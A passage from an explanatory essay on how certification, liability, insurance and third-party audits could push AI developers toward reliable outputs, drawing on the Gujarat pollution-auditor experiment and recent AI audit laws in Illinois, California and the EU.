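Suppose the reliability is worth $30 to each user, the delay costs each user $6 and the AI model costs $6 more per user to run. Each user who switches to it creates a net gain of $18. But if only 30 percent understand the certificate, users would pay only $3 extra on average, which doesn't cover the added running cost. The table applies the economic model's formulas to a market where users are moderately loyal to each firm (a loyalty parameter of 10). Profits are averaged over all users in the market, before development and certification costs.

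| Situation | Profit from selling the reliable model |
|---|---|
| 30% understand the certificate | $4.05 |
| 80% understand it | $9.80 |
| 30% understand it, and liability adds $10 per user to the cheap model's relative cost | $7.61 |

Each firm earns $5 if both sell the cheap model, so at 30 percent neither would switch to the reliable one, even if developing it cost nothing. Teaching users to read certificates could change this, and so could liability, which works even when users understand nothing about reliability. A minimum standard would remove the cheap model from the market. Both firms would then have to pay to develop the reliable one, and people who wanted a quick draft they could easily check would lose the faster tool.

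Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the three policies are not interchangeable. They suggest combining two of them by reducing the liability of providers that pass an audit. Their model is not based on data, and it assumes that a certifier can measure reliability and always reports it truthfully. Both assumptions are doubtful for superhuman tasks.

### What an insurer needs to know

Insurance could replace the risk of a rare, expensive lawsuit with a regular premium. A laboratory with better oversight would pay less, and an insurer could refuse to cover one with no oversight. To set the premium, the insurer needs to know how often errors lead to claims, how much the claims cost and whether many are likely to arrive at once.

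Car insurers can estimate claim rates from millions of accidents. If one AI contract in a thousand produces a claim each year, an insurer needs about 100,000 contract-years to see 100 claims, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. The laboratory may have replaced the model several times before the insurer has that much data.

Shared errors are a bigger difficulty. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000. It expects to pay $10 million, and if the losses are independent, the total will rarely differ from that by more than a few million. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion.

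The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the Financial Times reported on a policy from the start-up Armilla, sold through Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. Other insurers are more cautious, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Performance is easiest to insure when the insurer can measure it, but insurers cannot easily measure much of the work that buyers find hardest to check.

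Insurers also base premiums on the claims they expect, and an error that nobody notices produces no claim. In the strategy-report example, one report in ten was wrong and each error cost the buyer $1,500,000, so the average harm was $150,000 per report. If buyers detect 5 percent of errors, an insurer that compensates them in full expects to pay only $7,500 per report. Better oversight would reduce this to $1,500, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to $6,000. The laboratory would turn the discount down because the oversight costs $40,000.

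### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor can look for errors before anyone makes a claim, but may have reasons not to report them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

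Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
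- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 percent actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a full one cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

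The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing better people. The plants also polluted less, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect what he reports. It does not show how much depends on who pays him, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together. It also relied on engineers being able to return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and measure the pollution again. Superhuman tasks don't allow this kind of check. Nobody can test the central assumption of a fifteen-year strategy by measuring it again.

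### What auditors of AI have to examine

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue.

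The bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor checks whether they have complied with the law, so a laboratory could pass the audit even if one in ten of its strategy reports was wrong.

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. Developers do not have to hire one. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

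Under an early version of SB 813, courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This resembles the combination of audits and reduced liability that Zhang and colleagues favour. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use these powers to check compliance and investigate systemic risks, such as serious threats to public health or security. A separate part of the Act deals more directly with whether outputs are correct. It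 requires certain high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to declare how accurate they are. These include some systems used in hiring and credit scoring, but the high-risk list does not cover business strategy.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies agreed to arrangements that include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

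| Measure | Is the examination compulsory? | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Compliance with safety duties |
| California SB 813 | No | Internal controls needed for legal compliance |
| California AB 1405 | No, it registers auditors | The auditors' independence and standards |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Yes, if the Commission decides to use them | Legal compliance and systemic risks |
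| White House accord | No | Internal controls |

None of these measures requires anyone to check whether ordinary answers are correct. They could still help buyers indirectly, since an auditor who examines a laboratory's controls may discover that it doesn't test its models properly.

Illinois and California also let the laboratory choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 bars the auditors it designates from accepting a fee that depends on their findings. But an auditor with a fixed fee may still want the client to hire them again next year. Gujarat dealt with this by assigning auditors at random and repeating some of their measurements.

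### Checking a sample for every buyer

Courts, insurers and auditors can penalise a wrong answer only if someone can show that it is wrong. But they don't need to check every answer, and they can spend much more on each check than a single buyer could.

Suppose an auditor pays specialists $50,000 each to examine 400 randomly chosen strategy reports. The total is $20 million, which no buyer would spend to check one supplier, but spread over 10,000 contracts it comes to $2,000 each. If the specialists find errors in 10 percent of the sample, the share of all reports with errors they can recognise is probably between 7 and 13 percent. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the careless seller in the earlier example from the careful one, who gets 2 percent wrong. Buyers could then pay the careful seller more without checking the reports they buy.

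An auditor can also inspect how a laboratory produced the work. With access to its records, the auditor could confirm that the laboratory ran the critics it advertised and acted on what they found. Such an audit would stop a seller from charging for oversight it skipped, but would not show that the critics work.

Spending more does not help if the specialists make the same mistakes as the AI, which a laboratory's own staff may do. Examining another 4,000 reports would make their estimate of the error rate more precise but no more accurate.

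An auditor could compare AI systems without explaining why any particular company did badly, just as a drug trial compares two groups without explaining what went wrong with a particular patient. The auditor would randomly assign companies to use one of two systems and compare their profits. This could work well for sales forecasts, which prove right or wrong within months. For long-run strategy, the trial would have to be very large. If companies' results typically vary by 50 percentage points for other reasons, detecting an average difference of 5 points would take about 1,600 companies in each group. The trial would also take fifteen years, and the laboratory would probably have stopped selling both systems long before it ended.
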